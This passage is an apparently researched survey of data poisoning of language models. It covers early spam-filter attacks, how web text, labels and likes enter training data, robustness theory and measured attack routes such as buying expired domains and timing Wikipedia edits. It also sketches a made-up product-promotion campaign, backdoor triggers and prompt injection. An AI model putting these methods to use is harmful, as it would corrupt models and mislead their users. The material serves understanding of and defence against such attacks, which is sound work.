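# Data poisoning of language models by malicious contributors: planted text, false labels and manipulated likes

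## What data poisoning is and who supplies the training data

Data poisoning means deliberately supplying or altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable because they learn largely from people their developers do not know, including people who write websites and forum posts, hired raters and ordinary users. Anyone whose text, labels or votes end up in a training set is a contributor, whether or not they know it. Most contributors mean no harm, but poisoners use the same channels. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses the term more broadly for any attack during training, including tampering with the model itself. Poisoning by contributors is the kind that requires no access to the developer's computers.

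Data poisoning is older than language models. In the early 2000s, email programs began to include spam filters that learned from the mail each user marked as spam and the mail they kept. Such a filter counted how often a word occurred in each group and used those counts to score new messages. Spammers began padding their messages with innocent words, usually just to get one message through. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, described how padding could also corrupt the filter. If spammers filled their messages with everyday English and recipients marked those messages as spam, the filter would learn to treat everyday English as a sign of spam and start throwing out legitimate mail. To test this, they added 100 words, drawn from a list of the thousand most common in English, to the body of every spam message in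 a public collection of 2,893 emails. The filter's precision (the share of flagged messages that really were spam) fell from 85% to 67%. In a version that used only the most informative words, it fell from 94% to 84%.

Every label in that attack is correct, since the messages are spam. The damage comes from combining text the attacker wrote with a label the victim supplied.

People disagreed about how much this mattered. A SpamAssassin (2004) presentation, about a widely used filter, listed it as an attack that does work. Stern and colleagues themselves saw no immediate danger, because all the biggest spammers would have to join in and existing filters had already learned from plenty of clean mail. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published attacks and judged poisoning real but either impractical or defeatable. His own variant took 341,700 extra messages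 to get 101 spams delivered. Then, in 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the popular filter SpamBayes useless while controlling only 1% of the messages it learned from. (NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system for recognising computer worms, but the 2004 report fits its definition and is two years older.)

### From web page to chatbot

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of language models seldom publish full details of their training data, which makes it hard for content creators to find out whether a model learned from their work. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Its developers released the data for every stage of training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

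Data collection starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links and stores the pages it finds. Site owners control all the text on their own pages, and some already use that control against AI developers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, describe a service called Poison Fountain, which gives crawlers text and code that look normal but are wrong. Commenters can add a few lines to other people's pages, and those lines are often collected with the page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a simulation in which about 72% of planted comments remained after web pages were converted to plain text.

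That step is part of curation, in which the developer extracts, deduplicates and filters the collected text to decide what to train on. Zhang and colleagues describe a typical pipeline that extracts the main text, identifies its language, applies rules of thumb about quality and removes near-duplicates. Some pipelines also use a trained classifier to score quality. Curation for Olmo 3 produced a pool of 9 trillion tokens, from which the developers composed a mix of about 6 trillion. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads, about three quarters of an English word.) Contributors don't control curation, but it can help them. Ettinger and colleagues repeat the web text that scores highest for quality. In their published example, they drop the bottom 40% and include the top 5% seven times. A poisoned page that passed for excellent writing could be in that top 5%.

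Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, teaches the model to predict the next token of this mostly web text. Olmo 3's sources also include code from GitHub, academic PDFs and Wikipedia, and a shorter follow-up stage adds 5.9 billion tokens of questions and answers derived from Reddit. So the contributors also include programmers, encyclopedia editors and Reddit users, who control some of the training text. Ordinary users can supply a very large share of the data. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) reports that social media conversations made up half of the training data of Google's Pathways Language Model, from 2022.

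Dataset publishers are easier to overlook. Olmo 3's developers took their scientific preprints from a ready-made dataset, whose makers had taken them from another dataset. Each publisher in such a chain can alter the text and any labels.

Post-training comprises the later stages of training, which turn a pretrained model into an assistant using example answers, preferences and rewards. Whoever writes an example answer has a particularly direct influence on the model, because it learns to give that answer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million examples in post-training. About 302,000 of them came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, so members of the public contributed to roughly one example in seven.

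The next kind of training data is preference data, which records which of two answers a person preferred, or whether a person approved of a single answer. *Alignment Pretraining* used 150,000 preference pairs. Developers often pay annotators for these judgements, and an annotator who only compares answers controls the labels but not the text. The developer can train the language model directly on the comparisons, or use them to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model on those scores. If the developer has another model compare the answers, annotators no longer contribute to the data, but the people who wrote the questions still do.

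After a chatbot's release, users can also supply training data through user votes, which are thumbs-up, thumbs-down or other reactions to its answers. The developer may use these votes as preference data for the next version. Users control the question and the vote, but not the answer.

Some of these positions are easier to reach than others. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says that anyone can put text on the web, where it may be used for pretraining, whereas attacks on later stages assume access that arbitrary web participants lack. The claim about later stages seems right for the work of paid annotators, but it is less convincing for chat logs and user votes, which anyone with an account can produce.

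### Why a label or a like is training data

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to make one quantity as small as possible. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that quantity as a sum over everybody who supplied data. In slightly simplified notation:

Loss(θ) = Σₙ Σ ℓ( f(y; θ), z ) + R(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights. The outer sum runs over the contributors n, and the inner sum over the pairs (y, z) that contributor n supplied, where y is an input and z the output recorded for it. The model's prediction is f(y; θ), and ℓ is the penalty for missing z. The last term, R(θ), discourages extreme weights and does not depend on the data. The formula does not distinguish honest contributors from dishonest ones, so every pair pulls the weights towards predicting its z.

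For a sentence on a web page, y is the text so far and z is the next token. For a spam filter, y is a message and z is whether the user marked it as spam. When an annotator compares two answers, y is the question with both answers and z is the annotator's choice. For a like, y is the post and z is the approval. El-Mhamdi and colleagues count likes and shares from fake accounts among the ways to poison a model. They argue more broadly that a model cannot be both accurate and safe from malicious data providers.

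Engagement signals, such as likes, upvotes, shares and stars, can also affect training without appearing as z. If a developer keeps only forum posts with enough upvotes, the votes determine which pairs enter the sum.

When a reward model already favours the true answer, a false label changes its scores more than another honest label does. Reward models commonly learn from the loss −ln σ(a − b), where a is the score of the answer that the annotator chose, b is the score of the other answer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose that honest labels have already put the true answer two points ahead. Another honest label on that pair incurs a loss of 0.13 and hardly moves the scores, while a false label incurs a loss of 2.13 and pushes them about seven times as hard in the opposite direction. Honest labels can still prevail if there are enough of them.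 With nine honest labels against one false label, and nothing else affecting the scores, the gap settles at ln 9, or about 2.2 points in favour of the true answer. With one of each, it settles at zero. The attacker therefore does best on questions that nobody else has labelled, because no honest labels counteract the false ones.

### Poison rate and poison count

The poison rate is the share of all training data that is poisoned, and the poison count is the number of poisoned documents or examples. Suppose an attacker gets 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each into a training set of 6 trillion tokens. The poison count is 250, and the poison rate is 250,000 divided by 6 trillion, or about 0.000004%. If the developer then doubles the training set with clean text, the rate halves but the count stays at 250.

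The difference matters because a bigger training set protects a model only if an attack's success depends on the poisoning rate. At least one kind of attack seems not to depend on it. Zhang and colleagues cite the finding that 250 poisoned documents are enough for the attack to work on models of very different sizes.

A poison rate also depends on the unit used to measure it. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages in an experiment by Nelson and colleagues, a version built from a list of 90,000 words contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. Measured in tokens, the poison rate was about 86%.

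How well an attack works is measured separately, usually by the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker wanted.

### What the attacker may want

Some attackers want to degrade the model until nobody can use it, as in the spam-filter attacks. NIST calls this availability poisoning and observes that ordinary performance tests usually reveal it because the damage is so broad. A general shift in behaviour is harder to notice, because the model stays as capable as before but becomes, for example, more flattering or more willing to help with dangerous requests. Attackers with a narrower aim try to plant a false belief, so that the model answers wrongly on one subject and normally on the rest.

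A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a circumstance, such as a certain date. A developer who tests the model without the trigger sees nothing unusual.

Nelson and colleagues tried an early defence that measured how each new message changed an email filter's accuracy and rejected those that lowered it. In preliminary experiments, it caught every message in an attack that filled emails with a whole dictionary, and it rejected no other mail. It failed against an attack meant to block one specific future email, because the harm may not show until that email arrives.

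NIST notes that an attacker who controls labels can change a model's answer on a chosen target by inserting several examples with the wrong label, although ruining the whole model this way may take a large share of the data. An attacker who controls only the text has to use correct labels, as the spammers did. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calls these clean-label attacks, as opposed to dirty-label attacks, in which the label can be anything.

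### One false claim by three routes

In a made-up example, the seller of the Tarnwick water filter wants chatbots to repeat the false claim that it removes lead from tap water. The methods described next are possible in principle, but experiments are needed to show how well they work.

The seller can plant text by publishing a few dozen pages about the filter and commenting on other people's articles about plumbing. Zhang and colleagues found that curation filters keep or drop documents according to their format and do not check whether the content is correct, so curation offers limited protection. Each surviving page adds terms to the sum that make the claim a more likely continuation whenever the product's name comes up. Planted text has more influence for the Tarnwick than it would for a famous brand, because hardly anyone else writes about the Tarnwick and there is little honest text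 to counteract the claim.

A false preference label requires no writing. Suppose an annotator paid by the seller sees two answers to a question about lead in drinking water. One explains that the Tarnwick filter does not remove lead, the other recommends the Tarnwick, and the annotator marks the recommendation as better. The reward model learns to score such answers higher, and the language model learns to produce them. But the annotator can only judge what the developer sends, which may never include a question about this filter. The label's effect is also hard to predict, because the reward model could learn something about this one filter or learn to score confident recommendations higher in general.

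The seller can also buy likes. Five hundred upvotes can lift a forum post containing the claim over a developer's threshold for inclusion in the training data, and a sincere but mistaken customer may well have written the post. Hired accounts can also ask a chatbot about water filters until an answer contains the claim, then give that answer a thumbs-up. This works only if the model already produces the claim occasionally, though a leading question makes the claim more likely.

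### Prompt injection and live search

The seller can reach users more quickly without data poisoning, because many chatbots search the web while they answer. Sadeddine and colleagues describe this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds pages that match the user's question, adds them to the prompt and asks the model to answer from them. A page about the Tarnwick can reach users this way as soon as the search finds it, without changing the model's weights. The page stops influencing answers if it disappears from the search results, whereas a poisoned model keeps the claim until its developer retrains or corrects it.

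Prompt injection also does not change the model's weights. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document. When the model reads that material during a task, it follows the instructions as if the user had given them.

Attacks on spam filters fell into the same two groups. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu added common English words to a spam message that SpamBayes easily recognised. With 50 added words, the filter rated 984 of 1,000 variants "unsure" instead of spam, but the attack did not change the filter. Nelson and colleagues call attacks on the training data causative and attacks on the finished filter exploratory.

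A rough check for a chatbot is to ask the same model the question in a new conversation with search switched off. If it repeats the claim about the Tarnwick, the claim probably comes from the model's weights, although the model may also have made it up or learned it from somebody's honest mistake. Retrieved text can also become training data later. A page that a chatbot retrieves today may be part of a crawl next month, and a developer may later train on the conversation in which the chatbot quoted it. A chatbot repeating a planted falsehood is therefore not enough to show that its model was poisoned.

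## Theory: the limits of learning from untrusted contributors

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a model cannot be both accurate and safe from malicious contributors. They mean that developers could improve security with smaller models, less data or fewer contributors, but each of these would make the model less accurate. The theorems behind this claim concern simpler problems than training a language model, so the argument depends on how well they apply to language models.

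The paper counts likes and shares as poison, along with harmful text, and they can also work indirectly. Campaign accounts systematically like and share authentic users' messages that suit the campaign, which encourages those users to post more of the same. The harmful text in the training data then comes from real people who believe it, so it remains even if a developer removes every fake account.

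### The premises

El-Mhamdi and colleagues first argue that developers who want as much text as possible have to take it from the general public. They put the English Wikipedia at about 4 billion words and all the world's books at about 10 trillion. A billion people who each type 300 words a day would produce a hundred times as much text as the books within ten years. In Google's Pathways model, Wikipedia supplied 4% of the training data and books 13%.

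The next premise is that models are most accurate when they have enough weights to memorise their training data. The largest models are assumed to have about 10¹² weights. In a linear model, each example constrains the weights in only one direction. If there are more weights than examples, many directions have no honest data, and an attacker who supplies the only example along one of them controls the weights in that direction.

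One theorem applies to attacks meant to make a model fail on one particular input. The error rate that the best attack can cause grows at least in proportion to d·p/T, where p is the number of poisoned examples, T is the total number of examples, and d is the model's VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern it can fit. The attacker therefore needs roughly T/d poisoned examples to cause the failure. With a billion training examples, that is about 1,000 if d is one million and about one if d is one billion. If developers enlarge models in step with their data, T/d stays the same. That would fit the experiments in which the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although those experiments do not test this explanation.

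Today's language models may not have more dimensions than data. A model with a trillion weights, trained on the 6 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's mix, would have six tokens for every weight. This casts some doubt on the claim that a handful of examples is always enough, but it doesn't settle the question, because a neural network's VC dimension can exceed its number of weights.

Contributors also differ widely from one another. Some people would name Roger Federer as the greatest tennis player of all time and others Novak Djokovic, and they would still disagree however much each wrote. Even people who agree look different in the data, because each supplies so little of it. Someone who types 300 words a day for ten years produces about a million examples, or one for every million weights in a model with a trillion weights. If a person's examples vary around their true average with standard deviation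 σ in each of d dimensions, the average of s examples typically lies σ√(d/s) away from that true average. With one dimension per weight, this distance is about 1,000σ.

The result depends mostly on this premise. If honest contributors were a majority, all drew their data from the same distribution and could supply as much of it as needed, known methods could bring the training error caused by attackers as close to zero as the developer liked. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept this, but consider those conditions unrealistic for language.

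Finally, fake accounts are easy to create. Facebook removed around 6 billion of them in 2019, and text generators have since made them easier to run.

### From training a model to taking an average

The gradient of the training loss is a list with one number per weight. It gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Because the loss is a sum over contributors, its gradient is the sum of their individual gradients, or their average times the number of contributors. Each training step therefore depends on an average of vectors, one per contributor, which a malicious contributor can try to shift.

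Conversely, finding a mean is itself a learning problem. Suppose each contributor n has a favourite vector xₙ, and the loss is the sum of the squared distances between θ and every xₙ. The θ that minimises this loss is the mean of the xₙ. So no training method can withstand malicious contributors on every learning problem unless it can protect a mean from them.

The result still allows for a method that protects language models in particular. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that specific models may escape it, for instance if they learn nothing. They see no clear reason why transformers, the neural networks behind chatbots, would be a drastic exception, which is a reasonable suspicion but not a proof.

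An earlier theorem comes closer to real training. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) studied computers that train a model together while some of them can send arbitrary data. They proved that this task, even for neural networks, is equivalent to agreeing on an average. The best possible guarantee is that the gradient of the honest participants' average loss ends up no larger than about C·K, where K is the largest difference between two honest participants' gradients at the same weights and C is a constant that depends on the share of attackers. Doubling the disagreement among honest participants therefore doubles the room for manipulation. The guarantee covers only the size of the gradient, which can't be used to predict what a chatbot will answer about water filters.

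### Means, medians and the lower bound

A single false rating can move a mean by any amount if the software accepts any number. Suppose 100 people rate how well the Tarnwick filter removes lead, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the seller enters one million, the mean rises by almost 10,000.

A median, the middle value when the ratings are sorted, is much harder to move if a clear majority of honest raters agree. If 90 honest raters say 0 and 10 say 1, the seller needs 81 colluders voting 1 to change the median from 0 to 1. But if 51 honest raters say 0 and 49 say 1, three colluders are enough, because they make it 52 ones to 51 zeros.

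No cleverer rule removes this weakness entirely. Let N be the number of contributors and f the number of malicious ones, and let each contributor supply a vector. Call the mean of the honest vectors m, the developer's estimate of it m̂, and the largest distance between any two honest vectors Δ. The developer would like a guarantee of the form

‖m̂ − m‖ ≤ C · Δ

where ‖m̂ − m‖ is the distance between estimate and truth. The lower bound rules out any such guarantee with C smaller than f / (N − f).

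To see why, suppose that 10 of 100 contributors are malicious, and the developer does not know which. Ninety contributors report 0 and ten report 1. If the ten 1s are lies, all honest contributors reported 0, so Δ is 0 and the guarantee requires an estimate of 0. If ten of the 0s are lies instead, 80 honest contributors reported 0 and 10 reported 1, so their mean is 10/90, or about 0.11, and Δ is 1. The developer sees the same reports in both cases and so must give the same estimate. An estimate of 0 is correct in the first case and off by 10/90 in the second, which equals f / (N − f) times Δ. An estimate of about 0.055 would halve the worst error, but attackers would then shift the result even when all honest contributors agree.

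So the ten people who said 1 may be attackers or a minority with a sincere view. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) points out that a developer who discards outliers may be silencing minorities, and that an attacker can always claim to belong to one.

The unavoidable error grows faster than the share of attackers. It is about 1% of Δ with 1% malicious contributors, 11% with 10%, and 67% with 40%. At 50% or more, no guarantee of this form is possible for any C, because nobody can tell which half is honest. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* gives a bound that is twice as high relative to the number of honest participants, for computers that work together without a trusted centre and with unpredictable delays.

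Δ grows with the number of dimensions, d. If honest vectors scatter independently by σ in each dimension, they typically lie about σ√d from their centre. El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply this to a model with 10¹² weights and one malicious contributor in a thousand, a share they call extremely optimistic. With σ set to 1, Δ is about one million, and the distance between estimate and truth is at least about 1,000.

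An error of 1,000σ is less serious than it sounds, because spread evenly over 10¹² weights it amounts to a thousandth of σ per weight. An attacker would prefer to concentrate it in the few directions that affect one subject. But in any single direction chosen in advance, honest vectors differ by only about σ, so poisoned vectors large enough to shift the mean by 1,000σ would stand out to anyone who checked that direction. The reasoning also combines results from two different arrangements of honest vectors. The lower bound shows that some arrangement with a given Δ leads to the error, and the one above consists of two camps at opposite ends. The factor √d comes from vectors that scatter independently in all directions, which may be easier to defend. The error does depend on the share of attackers and on how much honest contributors disagree, but the figure of one million is only an illustration.

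### How much a poisoner can do with data alone

Much of this theory assumes a stronger attacker than a web author or an annotator. It comes from federated learning, in which users keep their data on their own devices and send gradients to a central server. A malicious user, called a Byzantine participant, can send any gradient, whereas someone who just supplies data can influence the model only through the gradients that data produces.

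Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that poisoned data can steer a model as effectively as false gradients. An attacker can easily turn poisoned data into a false gradient by computing the gradient on that data. They showed that the reverse is also possible in a system that learns a personal model for each user together with a shared one. If an attacker's false gradients converge and lead the shared model to some target, the attacker can also find a dataset that leads it as close to that target as they like. The proof replaces the false gradients with a fixed false personal model, then has the attacker label enough examples the way that model would. The system learns the false model from these labels just as it learns an honest user's preferences from theirs.

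In linear regression, one poisoned example can be enough. Its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label with the square of that number, so simple outlier checks may catch it. The attacker can avoid this by spreading the same influence over many examples of ordinary size, but the number of examples needed also grows with the square of the number of users.

One experiment tested a gradient attack on a system that learned to read handwritten digits. One attacker faced ten honest users with 6,000 images each and tried to make the shared model read every digit as the next one up. The attack worked when the system penalised the squared distance between personal and shared models, but failed when it penalised the plain distance, which limits each user's influence much as a median does. This was a small image task in 2022, so it provides little evidence about how current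 chatbots would fare.

The equivalence has not been proved for whole language models. The theorem requires a convex loss, whose graph has a single valley. It also requires a system that recovers any user's preferred weights from enough of that user's data. Deep neural networks generally fail this second condition, because swapping neurons changes the weights without changing what the network computes. Farhadkhani and colleagues apply their theory to such networks only when all layers except the last are fixed.

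Later theory supports part of the equivalence between poisoned data and made-up gradients but weakens another part. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) gives lower bounds on how well and how fast computers can learn together when some of them hold poisoned data. A method designed to resist made-up gradients reaches the same limits using a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values in each dimension before averaging. Under the paper's assumptions, a developer who prepares for attackers who send made-up gradients therefore gives up little if the attackers can only poison data.

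The two attackers differ more in their effect on generalisation, meaning how well the model does on data it has not seen. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that made-up gradients can harm generalisation more than poisoned data can. The mathematical regularity of the loss function restricts the gradients that poisoned data can produce, but it does not restrict made-up gradients.

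If attackers can change only labels, even the plain mean may be a good choice. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) argues this for data that differ widely between contributors. It assumes a limit on how far a poisoned gradient can lie from the overall one, and proves that such a limit exists for softmax regression, a standard way of sorting inputs into categories. In the 51 to 49 vote, for example, a similar limit applies if ratings must lie between 0 and 1. The three colluders then raise the mean only from 0.49 to 0.505, but move the median from 0 to 1. Likes, votes and preference labels all have this kind of cap, since one account can normally like a post only once. The number of accounts an attacker controls may matter more than the formula used to combine these signals, though only practical tests of vote aggregation can show how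 far this holds.

### Accuracy and truth

The lower bounds measure error against what honest contributors reported, rather than against the truth. If a thousand sincere customers wrongly believe that the Tarnwick removes lead, a perfectly robust method reproduces their mistake and has zero error by this measure. A developer could commission a laboratory test and reject the claim even if 90% of contributors supported it. The lower bounds don't rule this out, because they apply only to a developer who has nothing but the contributors' reports and cannot tell who is lying.

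This limits the argument most where reports can be checked independently, as in arithmetic or computer code. It matters less for contested questions, such as which posts count as abusive, because there may be nothing to check the reports against.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues make the same point and conclude that the theorems are too optimistic, because authentic users also write hate speech and misinformation that no model should repeat. A campaign can also do harm with accurate statements. The sugar industry, for example, promoted research on the dangers of fat and cholesterol to draw attention away from the dangers of sugar. Even if every document in such a campaign passed a fact-check, the campaign could still distort what a model treats as important.

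### Strategyproofness

A rule for combining people's reports is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want, whatever the others report. Strategyproofness addresses contributors who exaggerate, which is a more ordinary problem than deliberate attacks. Limiting the damage that attackers can do is a different goal.

Suppose five people choose how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their true preferences are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The mean is 4. If the person who wants 6 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 4.8, which is closer to what they want. The median stays at 4. That person could move it only by reporting a number below 4, which would take the result further from what they want. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) cites a 1980 result that generalised medians in one dimension are strategyproof even against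 groups who coordinate their reports.

Strategyproofness does not make a system safe from poisoning. In the 51 to 49 vote, the three colluders want the answer to be 1, and they reverse the median by voting for what they actually want. The seller of the Tarnwick also sincerely wants chatbots to recommend it. A strategyproof rule gives such a person no reason to exaggerate, but it still counts their vote once for every account they control.

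Choosing a median is harder with more than one dimension. A developer can take the median separately for each dimension, or use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's vectors. The geometric median slightly rewards false reports. Separate medians discourage them better but can produce a result that makes no sense. If three people each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, the separate medians give every project nothing, while the geometric median gives each project a third. In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues considered the general problem of strategyproof learning mostly unsolved.

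In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied labellers who misreport their preferences. In their model, labellers compare answers, and each labeller's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. The developer wants to maximise the labellers' average satisfaction. They proved that two recent methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that a labeller can gain by lying, and that with one of these methods a single dishonest labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a labeller who disagrees with everyone else claims a strong preference about a feature that affects nobody's satisfaction, including their own.

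Full strategyproofness can greatly reduce labellers' average satisfaction with the model. With k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case, so with ten labellers it may achieve only a tenth. The proof treats the choice of a model as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which states that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Most labellers are poorly satisfied if the fixed labeller wants the opposite of what everyone else wants, or if nobody likes either of the two options.

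Kleine Buening and colleagues then relax the requirement. Their method estimates each labeller's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. If the developer can also adjust the features independently, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. The chosen model also gets close to the best possible one as the numbers of labellers and comparisons increase. The method could suit a team of hired annotators who each label thousands of pairs, but it fits users' votes on chatbot answers less well. The theory relies on plenty of data from each labeller, and many users may vote only a few times.

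### Choosing contributors and repairing the model

Developers can choose whom to learn from, which makes it less common for attackers and honest contributors to look identical. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that trustworthy sources contain too little data, and that models trained on them alone would be much worse. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2022, but they do not measure how much accuracy a developer would lose at each level of selectivity. Their reply is also more convincing for pretraining, which needs trillions of tokens, than for post-training, where a developer can check the identity of everyone who labels 150,000 preference pairs.

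They do recommend certifying contributors. One proposal is proof of personhood, which would give each person a single verifiable digital identity, so that someone with a thousand accounts would count only once. If developers also knew who supplied each document, they could discard everything from a contributor they caught poisoning the data. Neither measure ensures that contributors are honest, since authentic users also have reasons to promote certain views or products, as Farhadkhani and colleagues observe.

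El-Mhamdi and colleagues are sceptical about repairing models after training. They accept that fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more reliable dataset, seems to reduce harm, but say it guarantees little, since a model may behave well in most situations and badly when someone phrases a question unexpectedly. Hard-coded rules have the same weakness, because nobody can write a rule for every phrasing. On YouTube, for example, a search for "climate change" led to scientific videos, while one for "climate manipulation" led mostly to unscientific ones. Developers also have to carry each rule over to the next model. An automatic translator stopped assigning genders to gender-neutral Turkish pronouns in 2018, but the same fault turned up for Hungarian in 2021. El-Mhamdi and colleagues regard the hope of repairing models with user feedback as a dangerous illusion, since the feedback may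 come from fake accounts.

These examples all come from systems that are several years old. They show that repairs can miss cases, but not how often a poisoned behaviour survives fine-tuning or how many fake votes it takes to corrupt a model through its feedback. A method without a guarantee may still stop most attacks, but we can't tell from the theory which methods do.

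## Measurements of how outsiders' text gets into training sets

The theorems assume that the poisoned examples are already in the training set. Until 2023, most experiments did too. Researchers altered a dataset on their own computers and measured the effect on a model. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would get the examples in. They measured two routes, expired domains and Wikipedia edits, using datasets that anyone could download. Their figures date from 2022 and 2023 and are no longer current. A 2026 study estimated how many comments on ordinary web pages would end up in the training data of a recent language model.

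### Expired domains

For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, publishers of many image datasets release a list of links with captions instead of the images themselves. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from the original websites, which may have changed since the list was published. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone else can buy it and choose what the old links deliver. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new owner's images with the old captions.

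Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets that consist of links to images. Between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, with the highest shares in the oldest datasets. Not all of these domains were for sale, but $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of the images in any one of the datasets. For LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, that is about 40,000 images. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links and some domains had expired in the meantime.

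The attack only matters if people still download the images. To find out whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning only error messages. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

Researchers tested the effect of replacing images in a private copy of LAION-400M. To make a model mistake a certain picture for an apple, for instance, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions mentioned apples with that picture. The attack worked for 60% of the pictures they tried. A similar attack, meant to make a safety filter reject harmless pictures as pornographic, worked for 90%.

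Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already done this. They found one domain whose owner and images had both changed. It belonged to a domain dealer who was showing advertisements.

Buying a domain works less well against language models, because most of their text comes from stored copies of web pages, especially those in Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a new crawl every month or so. The purchase doesn't change existing copies, so the attacker would have to wait for the next crawl.

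### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers and instead publishes snapshots of all its articles, which developers use for training. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment is unlikely to be in a snapshot. But the snapshot software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could usually use the previous snapshot to predict, to within about half an hour, when the software would reach a given article. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the website ten minutes later.

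The researchers used 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, rather than making edits of their own, to measure how quickly editors undo bad edits. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour. After allowing for errors in the predicted times, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English articles. They acknowledge that anyone editing that many would run into rate limits and bans, so the figure is better read as the chance that a single well-timed edit succeeds. An attacker could improve that chance by trying again or by choosing articles that few people watch. Most of the other language editions they examined were easier to poison than the English one, and the figure for the easiest was 25.3%.

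Wikipedia was a bigger target for data poisoning in the era of smaller language models because it made up more of their training data. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential model from 2018. In Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3, it accounts for 0.067% of the documents.

### What the publishers changed

Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers protect against expired domains by adding a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so a downloader can discard any image that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now include hashes. The researchers also added a check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, but users have to turn it on. Three similar datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

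One reason for this reluctance is that a strict hash check discards harmless images along with poisoned ones, because websites often resize and recompress their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. When the publishers of LAION-400M heard about the attack, they made the hashes optional.

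Reviewers for the conference that published the work objected that the attack succeeds only where standard protections are missing. The researchers replied that these protections were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. The objection is a fair comment on how new the attack was, but it does not make the datasets any safer.

For Wikipedia, they suggested copying the articles in random order over a longer period, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that giving editors a day instead of five minutes to make corrections would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure helps against an edit that nobody recognises as false.

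Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but it is unclear whether it adopted either fix. In January 2026 it began publishing snapshots from a new system and reduced them from two a month to one. Wikimedia's public record of the change (2026) mentions neither random order nor a waiting period, and the file of current articles only still comes from the old system. Attackers now have half as many opportunities, but they may be able to predict them just as well.

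### From a comment to a training set

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, from July 2026, concerns a much larger part of the web: pages where strangers can leave comments. The researchers work at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and they used the filters that produced Dolma 3. They assume an attacker who posts comments automatically. They break down the chance that a randomly chosen page carries a planted comment into the training data as follows:

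P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

0.13% ≈ 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%

For the first factor, researchers searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive for the code of known comment systems and found it on 3.4% of them.

The researchers replaced existing comments in the stored copies of the pages with their own, without posting anything on real websites. Their comments were short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then converted the pages to plain text, which in our example would leave about 2,440 of the 3,400 comments.

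The filters come next, and they judge whole pages rather than individual comments:

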